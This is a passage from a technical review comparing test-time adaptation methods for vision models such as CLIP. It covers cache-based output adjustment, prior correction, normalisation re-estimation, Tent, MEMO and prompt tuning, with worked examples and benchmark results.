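to the logit of the stored image's class, where α sets the strength of the correction and β sets how quickly it fades as similarity falls. Take α = 2 and β = 5 for illustration. A stored dog with a similarity of 0.9 adds 1.21 to the dog logit, and a stored cat with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.16 to the cat logit. If the logits were 2.0 for cat and 1.5 for dog, they become 2.16 and 2.71, and the prediction changes to dog.

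TDA also has a negative cache for moderately uncertain images. For each of these images, the cache marks every class that CLIP gave a probability above 3%. It is meant to lower the scores of those classes when similar images appear later. In the formula Karmanov and colleagues print, two minus signs cancel, which would raise the scores instead. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) restates the rule as a subtraction, which fits the stated purpose.

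The cache depends on accurate pseudo-labels, a weakness that *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises about cache methods in general. Selecting low-entropy images filters out uncertain mistakes but not confident ones. A wolf image that CLIP confidently labels "husky" can stay in the husky queue for the rest of the stream, since only an image with even lower entropy can displace it. Images also don't expire, so a cache could still be full of clear daytime photographs after nightfall.

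Fuchs and colleagues object that α and β depend on the dataset and that choosing them well takes labelled examples. Karmanov and colleagues, however, report that they tuned all their settings on ImageNet's validation set and kept them fixed for the other datasets.

### Describing each class with a Gaussian

OGA, the method of Fuchs and colleagues, fills its cache by the same low-entropy rule but uses the contents differently. For each class k, it takes the mean μ_k of the stored features, typically from at most eight images, and it estimates one covariance matrix for all classes together. These define a bell-shaped distribution around each mean. An image with features f gets the class score

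g_k(f) = exp(−½ (f − μ_k)ᵀ P (f − μ_k)),

where P is an estimate of the inverse covariance. OGA then multiplies CLIP's probability for class k by g_k(f) raised to the power ν = 0.05, and normalises.

The small exponent keeps the feature scores from overwhelming CLIP's own prediction. The features have hundreds of dimensions, and small differences in many of them can make one class's score enormously larger than another's. Suppose an image scores e⁴⁰ times higher for dog than for cat. Without the exponent, CLIP's prediction would hardly count. With ν = 0.05, the factor is e², about 7.4, so a CLIP prediction of 90% cat would fall to 55%, and cat would still be the predicted class. Fuchs and colleagues call CLIP's prediction a "prior" in this formula, but it is computed separately for each image and does not represent how common the classes are.

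In a ten-class task, OGA has at most 80 images from which to estimate the covariance, fewer than the number of feature dimensions, so it uses a regularised estimate until the cache is large enough. Because the classes share one covariance, the part of the exponent that is quadratic in f is the same for every class and cancels, which leaves a score that is linear in the features. OGA therefore in effect adds a second linear classifier, built from test images, to the one CLIP already has.

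DoTA does without stored images altogether. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DOTA*, criticise TDA for forgetting whatever it drops from the cache, and instead keep running statistics to which every image contributes. If CLIP gives an image with features x a probability p_k for class k, the update is

μ_k ← (c_k μ_k + p_k x) / (c_k + p_k), and then c_k ← c_k + p_k.

Here c_k is the total probability that class k has received so far. The mean starts at CLIP's text vector for the class, with c_k = 1. The covariance follows a similar rule. If a new image has a 60% probability of being a dog, the dog mean moves 13% of the way towards it when c_k is 4, but only 0.15% when c_k is 400. DoTA adds the resulting Gaussian scores to CLIP's logits with a weight that starts near zero and rises to a fixed ceiling as more images arrive.

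This avoids TDA's forgetting, but DoTA's averages never reduce the weight of old images, so after a long daytime stream the class means would adjust slowly to a change to night. TDA can at least replace an old image as soon as a new one gets a more confident prediction.

TDA, OGA and DoTA all take their pseudo-labels or probabilities from the unmodified CLIP model, so although a bad entry in the memory can spoil later predictions, it can't cause later images to be stored under the wrong label. For the same reason, though, more data does not remove CLIP's systematic mistakes. If CLIP labels most huskies as wolves, the "wolf" statistics will describe huskies more precisely as more images arrive.

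Other methods combine these ideas. Huang and colleagues describe ECALP as spreading labels over a graph of cached features. This is close to running LAME on a history instead of a batch. ADAPT, from *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025), models each class as a Gaussian and can work on single images, batches or a whole test set.

### Tracking the class shares of a stream

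OnZeta keeps no images and mainly tracks how much probability each class has received. Huang and colleagues describe it as estimating the class priors from the stream, but the rule that Qian and Hu (2024) give in *Online Zero-Shot Classification with CLIP* is closer to enforcing a minimum share for each class. With C classes, the minimum is α/C, where α is a setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to TDA's α). Each class j has a number ρ_j that starts at zero. OnZeta multiplies CLIP's probability for the class by exp(ρ_j), normalises to get the corrected probability p_j, and then updates

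ρ_j ← max(0, ρ_j − η (p_j − α/C)),

where η is a step size. Classes that receive less than the minimum build up a bonus, and classes that receive more lose theirs.

In an example with two classes, α = 1 and a step size of 1, the first image has probabilities (0.8, 0.2). Class 2 is 0.3 below its target of 0.5, so ρ_2 becomes 0.3. The second image has probabilities (0.55, 0.45). Multiplying its class-2 probability by exp(0.3) = 1.35 and normalising gives (0.475, 0.525), which changes the prediction from class 1 to class 2.

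If the two images had been neighbours in a batch, LAME would have pushed the second one the other way, because it strengthens classes that are common among similar images, while OnZeta strengthens those that have been rare so far. OnZeta with α = 1 suits a stream whose classes are equally frequent. On the balanced ImageNet test data, raising α from 0 to 1 improved one CLIP model's accuracy from 60.3% to 62.0%. In a clinic where 90% of patients are healthy, the same setting would push predictions towards equal numbers of healthy and sick patients. A smaller α weakens this push, but someone still has to choose its value without labels. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) addresses this weakness by modelling how the class shares change during the stream.

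OnZeta's second component makes the method harder to classify, because it uses gradient descent with a learning rate but leaves CLIP's own weights fixed. CLIP's image and text features occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space, so text vectors are imperfect class centres for images. OnZeta therefore learns a second set of class vectors, which start as copies of the text vectors. After each image, it takes one gradient step to bring the new vectors' predictions closer to the corrected probabilities above. The gradient doesn't pass through either encoder.

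The final prediction mixes the two sets of probabilities. The weight on the learned vectors grows in proportion to √(i/n) for the i-th of n images, because the vectors are unreliable early on. Computing this weight requires knowing n in advance, which is easy on a benchmark but usually impossible for a camera that runs all day.

### Rebuilding the final classifier

TDA, OGA and DoTA add to the original classifier's scores. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) proposes T3A, which replaces the original classifier. T3A works on ordinary networks whose last layer is linear, with one weight vector per class.

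For each class, T3A keeps a support set that initially contains only the trained weight vector for that class, scaled to length one. When an image arrives, the trained classifier assigns it a class, and T3A adds the image's features, also scaled to length one, to that class's set. It then drops the entries with the most uncertain predictions and averages the rest within each class. T3A makes its prediction using these averages instead of the trained weight vectors.

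Suppose the features were just two numbers, with weight vectors (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog. Earlier images have added (0.96, 0.28) to the cat set and (0.6, 0.8) to the dog set. A new image has features (0.72, 0.69), so the trained classifier scores it 0.72 for cat and 0.69 for dog. T3A puts it in the cat set, but with a limit of two entries per set, the filter drops it because its prediction is the least certain. The averages are (0.98, 0.14) for cat and (0.3, 0.9) for dog, which give the image scores of 0.80 and 0.84, so T3A predicts dog. Without the filter, the image would have moved the cat average closer to its own features, and T3A would have predicted cat.

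T3A is a borderline case between adjusting outputs and updating weights because it discards trained weights but uses no loss, learning rate or gradients. OGA also averages test features, but it keeps more of the original model because it always includes CLIP's prediction in the result. In T3A, the trained weight vector is only one entry among many in the support set and can drop out of it.

Iwasawa and Matsuo also measured the most that a new last layer could improve accuracy, by retraining parts of a network with labels from the new domain. On VLCS, a benchmark made from four photographic datasets, retraining only the last layer raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 84.7%. Most of the available improvement on VLCS therefore didn't require new features. T3A uses no labels and gains much less, an average of 1.5 points over four benchmarks.

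### When there is only one image

A system that handles one image at a time and keeps no memory can still run the frozen model on altered copies of the image, such as crops. Many crops are useless because they miss the object, so TPT, the prompt-tuning method, discards the copies with high-entropy predictions before its gradient step. Huang and colleagues found that this filter alone accounted for roughly three points of TPT's accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing good copies.

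ZERO keeps TPT's copies and filter but removes the gradient step. Each remaining copy casts one vote for its most probable class, and the class with the most votes wins. Voting can give a different answer from averaging the probabilities. Suppose three copies give dog 55% and cat 45%, and two give dog 5% and cat 95%. Dog wins the vote three to two, but cat has the higher average probability, at 65%. Voting limits the influence of a few overconfident copies, but it also ignores confidence that may be justified.

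MTA combines the features of the copies instead of their predictions. It uses a form of mean shift, a procedure for finding the densest region in a set of points. Basic mean shift starts from one point, averages all the points with more weight on those nearby, moves to that average and repeats. If four copies had one-number features of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the plain mean would be about 2.1, which is close to none of them. Mean shift with a narrow weighting would settle near 1.1, and the outlier would have almost no effect. MTA then compares the resulting feature vector with CLIP's text vectors as usual.

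Both methods depend on most of the surviving copies being informative. They can help when a distracting background or an awkward crop caused the mistake. If fog covers the entire photograph, it covers every copy too, and the model may predict the same wrong class for all of them.

### What each method needs

Prior correction needs only predicted probabilities, so it works on a model behind an interface that returns nothing else. Most of the methods here also need the features. The exception is ZERO, which needs only the predictions for many copies of the input.

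| Method | What it uses for a prediction | What it keeps for later |
|---|---|---|
| LAME | Features of a whole batch | Nothing |
| TDA | Features and a history | A few images' features per class |
| OGA | Features and a history | The same, plus class means and a covariance |
| DoTA | Features and a history | Class means, covariances and counts |
| OnZeta | Features, a history and the stream's length | One number and one vector per class |
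| T3A | Features, a history and the trained last layer | Confident images' features per class |
| ZERO | Predictions for many copies | Nothing |
| MTA | Features of many copies | Nothing |

None of these requirements takes up much memory on a modern graphics card. Huang and colleagues measured peak memory use of 0.75 GiB for CLIP alone, 1.31 for OnZeta, 1.34 for TDA, 1.65 for MTA, 1.78 for ZERO and 1.99 for DoTA. TPT, which must store intermediate values for its gradient step, needed 3.80 GiB.

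Estimates of the time saved vary much more. Karmanov and colleagues report that one CLIP model processed ImageNet in 12 minutes on its own, 16 minutes with TDA, and 12 hours and 50 minutes with TPT, about 48 times as long as with TDA. In the shared code of Huang and colleagues, most methods that keep the parameters fixed took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image, while TPT took about three times as long, at 0.35 seconds. Avoiding gradients is faster in both comparisons, but how much faster evidently depends on the implementation and hardware.

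Using a history of earlier inputs also makes predictions depend on the order of the data. TDA and DoTA give little or no help on the first images in a stream, and they can label the same image differently at different times because different images came before it. With LAME, the label can depend on the other images in the batch. Reproducing a disputed prediction therefore requires saving the image along with the batch for LAME, or with the state of the memory for TDA and DoTA. ZERO and MTA require only the image and the random choices used to make its copies.

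## What can weight updates repair that output adjustment cannot?

When a corruption distorts a network's features, a small change inside the network can sometimes repair mistakes that no correction at the output can.

### Mistakes that no threshold can fix

In a two-class problem, prior correction multiplies the odds of the positive class by the same number for every input, which adds a constant to the log-odds (the difference between the two logits). If the classes were equally common in training and the positive class now has a 20% share, the constant is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Inputs with log-odds of 2 and 1 move to 0.61 and −0.39, so the second changes class but still ranks below the first. Prior correction only moves the threshold and leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged, however well the new priors are estimated. With more classes, the same is true when inputs are ranked by the odds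 between any two of them.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, is even more limited because it divides every logit by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but never the top class.

Suppose a network computes the log-odds of the positive class as 4a + 4b. Feature a is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. Feature b is +0.1 or −0.1 and is unrelated to the class. On clean data, positive inputs score 4.4 or 3.6 and negative ones −3.6 or −4.4, so the network is always right. Now suppose a corruption multiplies b by 20.

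| Class | a | b after corruption | Score | Score after rescaling b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1 | +2 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Positive | +1 | −2 | −4 | 3.6 |
| Negative | −1 | +2 | 4 | −3.6 |
| Negative | −1 | −2 | −12 | −4.4 |

If the four kinds of input are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The class shares are the same as before, so prior correction with the true priors changes nothing. EM doesn't help either, because the predictions still average 50%. No threshold separates the classes, since one kind of positive input scores below one kind of negative input. Even the best threshold gets only 75% right, and finding it requires labels.

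The four scores all differ, so a rule other than a threshold could work in principle. It could label −4 as positive and 4 as negative, but nobody would know to do this without labels. If the corruption had multiplied b by 10 instead of 20, the second and third kinds would both score 0, and no function of the score could separate them.

Comparing features doesn't correct the predictions. In a batch with one input of each kind, the input (+1, −2) lies at a distance of 2 from (−1, −2) and 4 from (+1, +2), so its nearest neighbour shares its b but not its class. With an affinity of 1 between nearest neighbours, LAME moves this positive input's score from −4 to about −5, making the wrong prediction more confident. In a larger batch, the nearest neighbours would be inputs of the same kind with the same mistake. T3A groups test features by predicted class, which here always matches the sign of b,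 so it would also keep the wrong predictions.

The repair is to divide b by 20. The system isn't given that number, but it can find it without labels by comparing the standard deviation of b on the test batch, which is 2, with the training value of 0.1. Rescaling b to its training variance makes every prediction right again (last column of the table).

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

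Recomputing batch normalisation statistics, a borderline case of a weight update, does the same thing throughout a network. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) describes the case in which the new statistics undo a shift exactly. This happens when the shift turns each value x in a channel into cx + d, with the same c and d for every image and position. A channel is one feature that the network computes at every position in an image.

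For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and a corruption halves each value and adds 3. The new mean is 4 and the new standard deviation is 0.5. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the old mean, becomes 4.5. With the old statistics, the layer normalises this to (4.5 − 2)/1 = 2.5. With the new statistics, it gets (4.5 − 4)/0.5 = 1, the same value as for the clean image.

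Burns and Steinhardt also give an intuition for why real corruptions might act this way. Suppose green is evidence of a frog, and every image becomes greener. Slightly green images are now uninformative, and only very green ones are evidence of a frog. Subtracting the new mean makes that adjustment. Blur weakens the response of a feature that detects edges. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal, so the next layer receives inputs in the range it was trained on.

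A small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix them with the training statistics:

mean used = N/(N + n) × training mean + n/(N + n) × test mean,

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N is a setting that treats the training statistics as if they came from N extra images. With N = 16, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, or 6%, and a batch of 64 gets 80%. In their experiments, even one image was enough to improve a standard network slightly. Without the training statistics, it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

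The images also need to have the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues adapted a network to each corruption separately, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. When they shuffled all 75 combinations of corruption and severity together, accuracy barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.1%, because a single mean and variance can't correct for all of them at once.

Some corruptions distort features in ways that no rescaling can undo. For example, a corruption that turns values of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9 keeps their order but changes their relative spacing. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) match percentiles instead of the mean and variance, which can reverse any change that preserves the order of a channel's values. The method needs percentiles computed from 10,000 training images, information that stricter methods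 don't have. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, updating the means and variances raised one network's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.1%, and matching percentiles raised it to 54.4%. For that network, at least, correcting scale and offset accounted for most of the gain from realignment.

The two-feature example also favors rescaling because b has its own channel. Suppose the network instead computed the channels a + b and a − b and used only the first for its decision. After the corruption, the first channel takes values of 3 and −1 for positive inputs and 1 and −3 for negative ones. Rescaling the channel leaves these values in the same order, so the mistakes remain. The class can still be recovered because the two channels add up to 2a, but this requires changing the weights that combine them.

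### Tent and the entropy gradient

Tent adds training to the new statistics. For each batch it does the following:

1. Run the batch through the network, computing each normalisation layer's mean and variance from the batch itself.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, and average over the batch.
4. Change the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy.

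(The diagram of the update in the paper by Wang and colleagues prints a plus sign before the gradient, but lowering the entropy requires a minus.)

To understand step 4, start with a single prediction. The derivative of its entropy with respect to the logit z_k of class k is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (ln p_k + H).

For probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), the entropy H is 0.673. The derivative of H with respect to the logit is −0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.673) = −0.097 for the first class and −0.4 × (−0.916 + 0.673) = +0.097 for the second. Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so the first rises and the second falls. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about (0.65, 0.35).

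Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions. If it adjusted each image's logits separately, each step would raise the leading class's logit the most, so every prediction would become more confident but no predicted class would change. Wang and colleagues call this a trivial solution and avoid it by optimising parameters shared across a whole batch of images.

When images share the updated weights, some images can change the predictions for others. With two classes and log-odds s, the derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the positive class. Suppose three images have log-odds of 2, 1.5 and −0.2, and the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to all three. A gradient descent step of size 1 on their total entropy changes the shift by 0.21 + 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.38. The third image's log-odds become 0.18, so its predicted class changes.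 If all three images belong to the positive class, this corrects the third prediction. The same mechanism can also push the predictions for a whole stream towards one class, a failure called collapse.

Prior correction could also shift the final log-odds, but Tent's scales and shifts are inside the network, where they can change how much one feature counts relative to another. Whether they change it in the right direction depends on the model's predictions. In the corrupted two-feature example, the predictions for the inputs that score 12 and −12 are already so confident that they contribute almost no gradient. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the inputs that score −4 and 4, which are both misclassified. Making those two predictions more confident requires a larger weight on b and a smaller one on a, so the update makes the model worse.

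Once b has its training variance back, the same loss has the opposite effect. All four scores have the correct sign, and the step raises the weight on a and slightly lowers the weight on b. In this example, the new statistics make the repair and entropy minimisation then strengthens it. Wang and colleagues found something similar in real networks, where leaving out the new statistics increased Tent's errors.

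Entropy minimisation is closely related to pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions as labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes entropy minimisation as a version of pseudo-labelling in which the model that supplies the labels and the model that learns from them are always the same. But the two methods weigh uncertain images differently. For a prediction of (0.6, 0.4), training on the leading class as a hard label pushes its logit up by 0.4, about four times as much as the entropy gradient does. With two classes, the entropy gradient is zero when the leading class has a probability of 50% or 100%, and largest at about 82%.

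A prediction made with 82% confidence may still be wrong, and with 1,000 classes many predictions are much less certain. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested which images are most useful for Tent to learn from, using ImageNet photographs with added noise. Images with low entropy helped the most, and including those with very high entropy lowered accuracy. Their method, EATA, therefore skips uncertain images and gives more weight to the most certain of the rest. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones.

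Some evidence suggests that Tent does more than restore the old features. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy images with those of the clean originals and those of a network adapted using the true labels. New statistics alone moved the features closer to the clean ones. Tent instead moved them closer to those of the network adapted with labels. Its changes also carried over to new images. When they adapted on one set of corrupted images and tested on another, the error rate was within 0.1 points of the rate from adapting on the same amount of data from the test images themselves.

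Letting Tent update more weights did not reliably help. In the same paper, updating the whole network never improved on the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer helped at first and then hurt. But on VisDA-C, where a network trained on rendered 3D models has to recognise real objects, updating everything except the final classifier cut the error rate from 45.6% to 39.6%. Adapting to a difference that large may require changes that scaling and shifting the network's features can't produce.

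### MEMO

MEMO (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) updates the weights using a single test image, whereas Tent needs a batch. It makes altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions over them, and takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of this average. The updated model then predicts the class of the unaltered image.

MEMO averages the copies' predictions before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose one copy gets probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and another gets (0.01, 0.99). Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so a loss that averaged the two entropies would leave almost nothing to reduce. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible for two classes. MEMO can only lower this by making the copies' predictions agree, so it can use a single image to change that image's prediction in a way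 that Tent's loss wouldn't allow.

Averaging over the copies without the gradient step is a form of output adjustment, so comparing it with MEMO shows what the weight update adds. Zhang and colleagues report that MEMO improved on plain averaging by 1% to 10% on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. By default, MEMO also mixes the image's own statistics into the normalisation layers, so the gradient step may not account for all of the improvement.

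Agreement between a model's predictions on altered copies of an input is evidence that the prediction is correct only if the copies differ in the features that could cause a mistake. In the two-feature example, a copy that leaves a and b unchanged produces the same mistake, and the gradient step then increases the model's confidence in it. MEMO could correct the mistake only if some of the alterations weakened b more than a.

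### Test-time prompt tuning

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces TPT, which applies a loss much like MEMO's to CLIP's text prompt. TPT makes 63 random crops of the image, adds the original, and keeps the 10% of these 64 views whose predictions have the lowest entropy. It averages those predictions and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average, changing only the four prompt tokens before each class name, which initially stand for "a photo of a". CLIP then computes new text vectors for all the classes and classifies the image.

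The prompt tokens are lists of numbers, so the tuned prompt needn't correspond to any words. All the classes share these tokens, so a single gradient step can move every text vector, but it can't move each one independently. On one CLIP model, tuning the prompt on all 64 views raised average accuracy over ImageNet and four of its variants from 44.2% to 45.9%, and filtering the views raised it to 47.3%. A second gradient step added about 0.4 points, and further steps added little.

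TPT leaves the image vector unchanged, so it can't repair distorted features as new statistics can. It can only change how much each feature counts. Shu and colleagues still found that updating the prompt gave the largest gain for CLIP when they compared it with updating the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model. Updating the image encoder did worst. They used MEMO's set-up and the best settings they could find for each option. Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts features that CLIP learned from a very large and varied dataset, whereas prompts "work outside the pre-trained model".

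This makes it hard to say in general which weights to change. Tent's results favour the normalisation layers, MEMO updates all the weights, and Shu and colleagues get their best results when they leave the encoders unchanged. The methods also adapt different models and use different numbers of images for each update. When a method has only one image to learn from, changing an encoder with millions of weights would plausibly do more harm than changing four tokens.

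### When changing the features doesn't help

Neither approach can recover information that the corruption has removed from the input. Suppose that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 is now added to each image's a. The best possible classifier would get only 63% of single images right. Rescaling a would not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together. Other images can sometimes supply the missing information. If nine frames of a video show the same object with independent noise, averaging a over them cuts the noise to a third and raises the best possible accuracy to 84%. Output adjustment can also use neighbouring frames, by pooling their predictions.

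A different problem arises when the information is present but the network never learned to use it. Burns and Steinhardt argued in 2021 that new statistics mainly correct changes in texture and style, because image classifiers of the time mostly detected those. In their tests, new statistics raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C but lowered it from 63.2% to 60.9% on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure.

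The drop on ImageNetV2 is partly due to cropping. Networks train on randomly cropped images, and their stored statistics reflect the cropping. When Burns and Steinhardt cropped the test images in the same way before computing new statistics, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 63.8%, 0.6 points above the unadapted network's. But that gain is tiny compared with the 13 points the network lost between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Schneider and colleagues saw no benefit from new statistics on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard networks misclassify, where the error rate stayed above 99%. They concluded that corrupted images still contain the features a network relies on, while on ImageNet-A the learned features are the main problem.

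Gradient-based methods have since done better on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues report that MEMO raised accuracy there by 1% to 4%. TPT raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 47.9% to 54.8%. Both methods use altered copies of each image, so their gains don't depend on a change that all the images share. Tent, which relies on shared changes, brought no improvement on ImageNetV2. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent increased the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the predictions were already wrong, so making them more confident was unlikely to help.

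Realigning features can also damage a model that needed only a different threshold. In an example from Burns and Steinhardt, two equally common classes have a single feature with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. The model classifies by the feature's sign, with an error rate of 2.3%. If the negative class grows to seven eighths of the data, each class's features stay the same, but the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. Shifting that mean back to 0 moves the negative class's mean to −0.5 and raises the error rate to 27%. Prior correction with the true class proportions would move the threshold to about 0.49 and lower the error rate to 1.4%.

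## Which approach gains more accuracy, and under which shifts?

Which approach gains more accuracy depends on the kind of shift. In experiments with CLIP, weight updates gained the most when noise, blur or weather effects corrupted the images. Methods that keep the weights fixed and store information from earlier images gained the most on specialised datasets, and the two approaches were almost equal on natural variants of ImageNet. The differences are larger with older image classifiers, where weight updates are far more accurate on corrupted images but far less accurate under label shift.

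The CLIP results come from TTABC, the shared codebase in which Huang and colleagues ran their 23 methods, Tent, and two Tent variants. They used one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

### CLIP under three kinds of shift

The table below gives average accuracies for a mid-sized CLIP model. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The fine-grained average covers ten datasets with their own classes, such as car models, flower species, textures and land types in satellite images. The corruption average covers ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

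TPS learns a shift for each class's text vector, using the same kind of filtered copies as TPT. SAR and DeYO are variants of Tent that skip unreliable images. DeYO also checks how much rearranging an image's patches changes the prediction.

| Method | What changes | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | Nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPT | Prompt | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
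| TPS | Class vectors | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.55% | 64.29% | 26.94% |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | 57.47% | 63.93% | 31.62% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |
| TDA | Memory | 58.50% | 66.49% | 27.86% |
| DoTA | Memory | 62.53% | 65.90% | 25.81% |
| ECALP | Memory | 60.21% | 68.03% | 29.76% |
| OnZeta | Memory and class vectors | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
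| ZERO | Probabilities only | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |

(Huang and colleagues also quote natural-shift averages of 64.46% for TPS and 64.16% for DoTA. Those include ordinary ImageNet, which the table leaves out.)

### Natural shifts

TPS has the highest average accuracy on natural shifts, but it leads DoTA by only half a point and started with more informative text than most methods. Most methods used the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, while TPS also used class descriptions generated by GPT-4. These descriptions probably account for several points of TPS's gain on ImageNet-A. CLIP alone scored 47.9% on that dataset. In the learning-rate tests, when the rate was so small that the update had almost no effect, TPT scored 48.1% and TPS scored 52.0%.

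Although TPS counts as a weight update, it changes only the class vectors, which act as CLIP's final classifier, and leaves both encoders alone. DoTA and ZERO don't change the image features either. The leading methods on natural shifts therefore all correct the last step of the prediction. They differ mainly in how they find the correction, which TPS does by gradient descent, DoTA from running statistics and ZERO by voting.

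ImageNet-A has a large effect on this average. TPS and DoTA both reached 58.4% there and ZERO reached 56.1%, while TDA and OnZeta stayed below 49%. The dataset contains objects in unusual positions and distracting surroundings, so a well-chosen crop can remove the source of the mistake. The order is different on ImageNet-Sketch, where OnZeta reached 52.1%, ECALP 51.7%, TPS 50.3% and ZERO 47.7%. Cropping a sketch does not change its style, but a record of earlier sketches can show what each class looks like in that style.

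Much of the improvement isn't specific to distribution shift. OnZeta raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 66.7% to 71.1%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with an average of 2.7 points on the natural shifts. DoTA raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 4.0 points and TPS by 3.6. CLIP learned to match images with captions in general, so these methods can help by fitting it to a particular set of classes, whether or not the images have changed.

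### Fine-grained datasets

The five best methods on the fine-grained datasets all keep a memory of test images and leave CLIP's weights fixed. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the memory supplies missing information. CLIP's text vectors may describe a rare aircraft or a satellite view poorly, and a history of test images can show how the class usually looks, which altered copies of one image can't do.

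The ranking depends heavily on EuroSAT, a ten-class satellite image dataset. TDA gained 12.1 points on EuroSAT and an average of 1.7 on the other nine datasets, while TPT gained nothing on EuroSAT and an average of 1.4 on the others. Most of TDA's advantage over TPT comes from this one dataset. Without EuroSAT, DPE would rise from sixth place to third, behind OnZeta and ECALP. DPE learns shifts to the class vectors by gradient descent and also keeps a cache, so it belongs partly to each approach.

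OnZeta still leads without EuroSAT, with an average gain of 4.5 points on the other nine datasets. But it ran with α = 1, the setting that favours equal class shares, and several of these datasets have equal or nearly equal classes. Food101, for example, has 250 test images of each dish. OnZeta also used seven prompt templates instead of one.

### Corruptions

On corrupted images, DeYO, which updates weights, gained 9.5 points over CLIP alone, while ECALP, the best method with fixed weights, gained 4.3. DeYO's larger gain is consistent with how noise and blur distort the features inside the image encoder. DeYO still recovered only 23% of the accuracy that CLIP lost when images were corrupted.

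Updating the normalisation layers doesn't guarantee a large gain. Tent gained just 1.4 points, less than TDA, which changes no weights. SAR and DeYO train the same kind of layer as Tent, so most of their advantage must come from how they choose and weight the images they learn from. Tent's small gain may also reflect the architecture. This CLIP model uses layer normalisation, which already computes a new mean and variance for every image. Tent therefore can't re-estimate batch statistics, a step that recovered much of the lost accuracy in older networks.

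The result may not hold for other versions of CLIP. When CLIP used ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, ECALP had the highest accuracy on corrupted images, at 14.0% against 11.3% for CLIP alone. BATCLIP, the only method tested on that network that updates normalisation layers, did worse than CLIP alone. Huang and colleagues don't report results for SAR or DeYO on ResNet-50.

The gains also depend on the kind of corruption. On images with Gaussian noise, BATCLIP raised the main CLIP model's accuracy from 13.3% to 19.4%, and ECALP raised it to 17.5%. On images with reduced contrast, TPS and DoTA did best, raising accuracy from 17.1% to 29.8% and 28.9%, respectively.

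### More evidence or more gradient steps?

Huang and colleagues tested how much extra gradient descent steps help on ImageNet-A. More steps should help a lot if gradient descent were the main source of improvement. Increasing the steps per image from one to 20 raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but the total running time grew from 26 minutes to more than six and a half hours. TPS gained only 0.7 points from the same change.

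They then kept a single step and varied the evidence, meaning the altered copies that the method learns from:

| Change | Gain for TPT | Gain for TPS |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps instead of one | 4.1 points | 0.7 points |
| More copies of each image | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Keeping only the most confident copies | 3.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Plain crops and flips instead of AugMix | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |

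Many prompt-tuning methods default to AugMix, which blends several distortions of an image. Replacing it with plain crops and flips improved TPS five times as much as taking 19 additional gradient steps.

Huang and colleagues conclude that evidence matters more than optimisation. The results clearly support this for TPS, but for TPT, extra steps gained slightly more accuracy than extra copies and took 15 times as long to run. ZERO offers a more direct comparison because it votes over similar copies without a gradient step. It scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A, the same as TPT after 20 steps.

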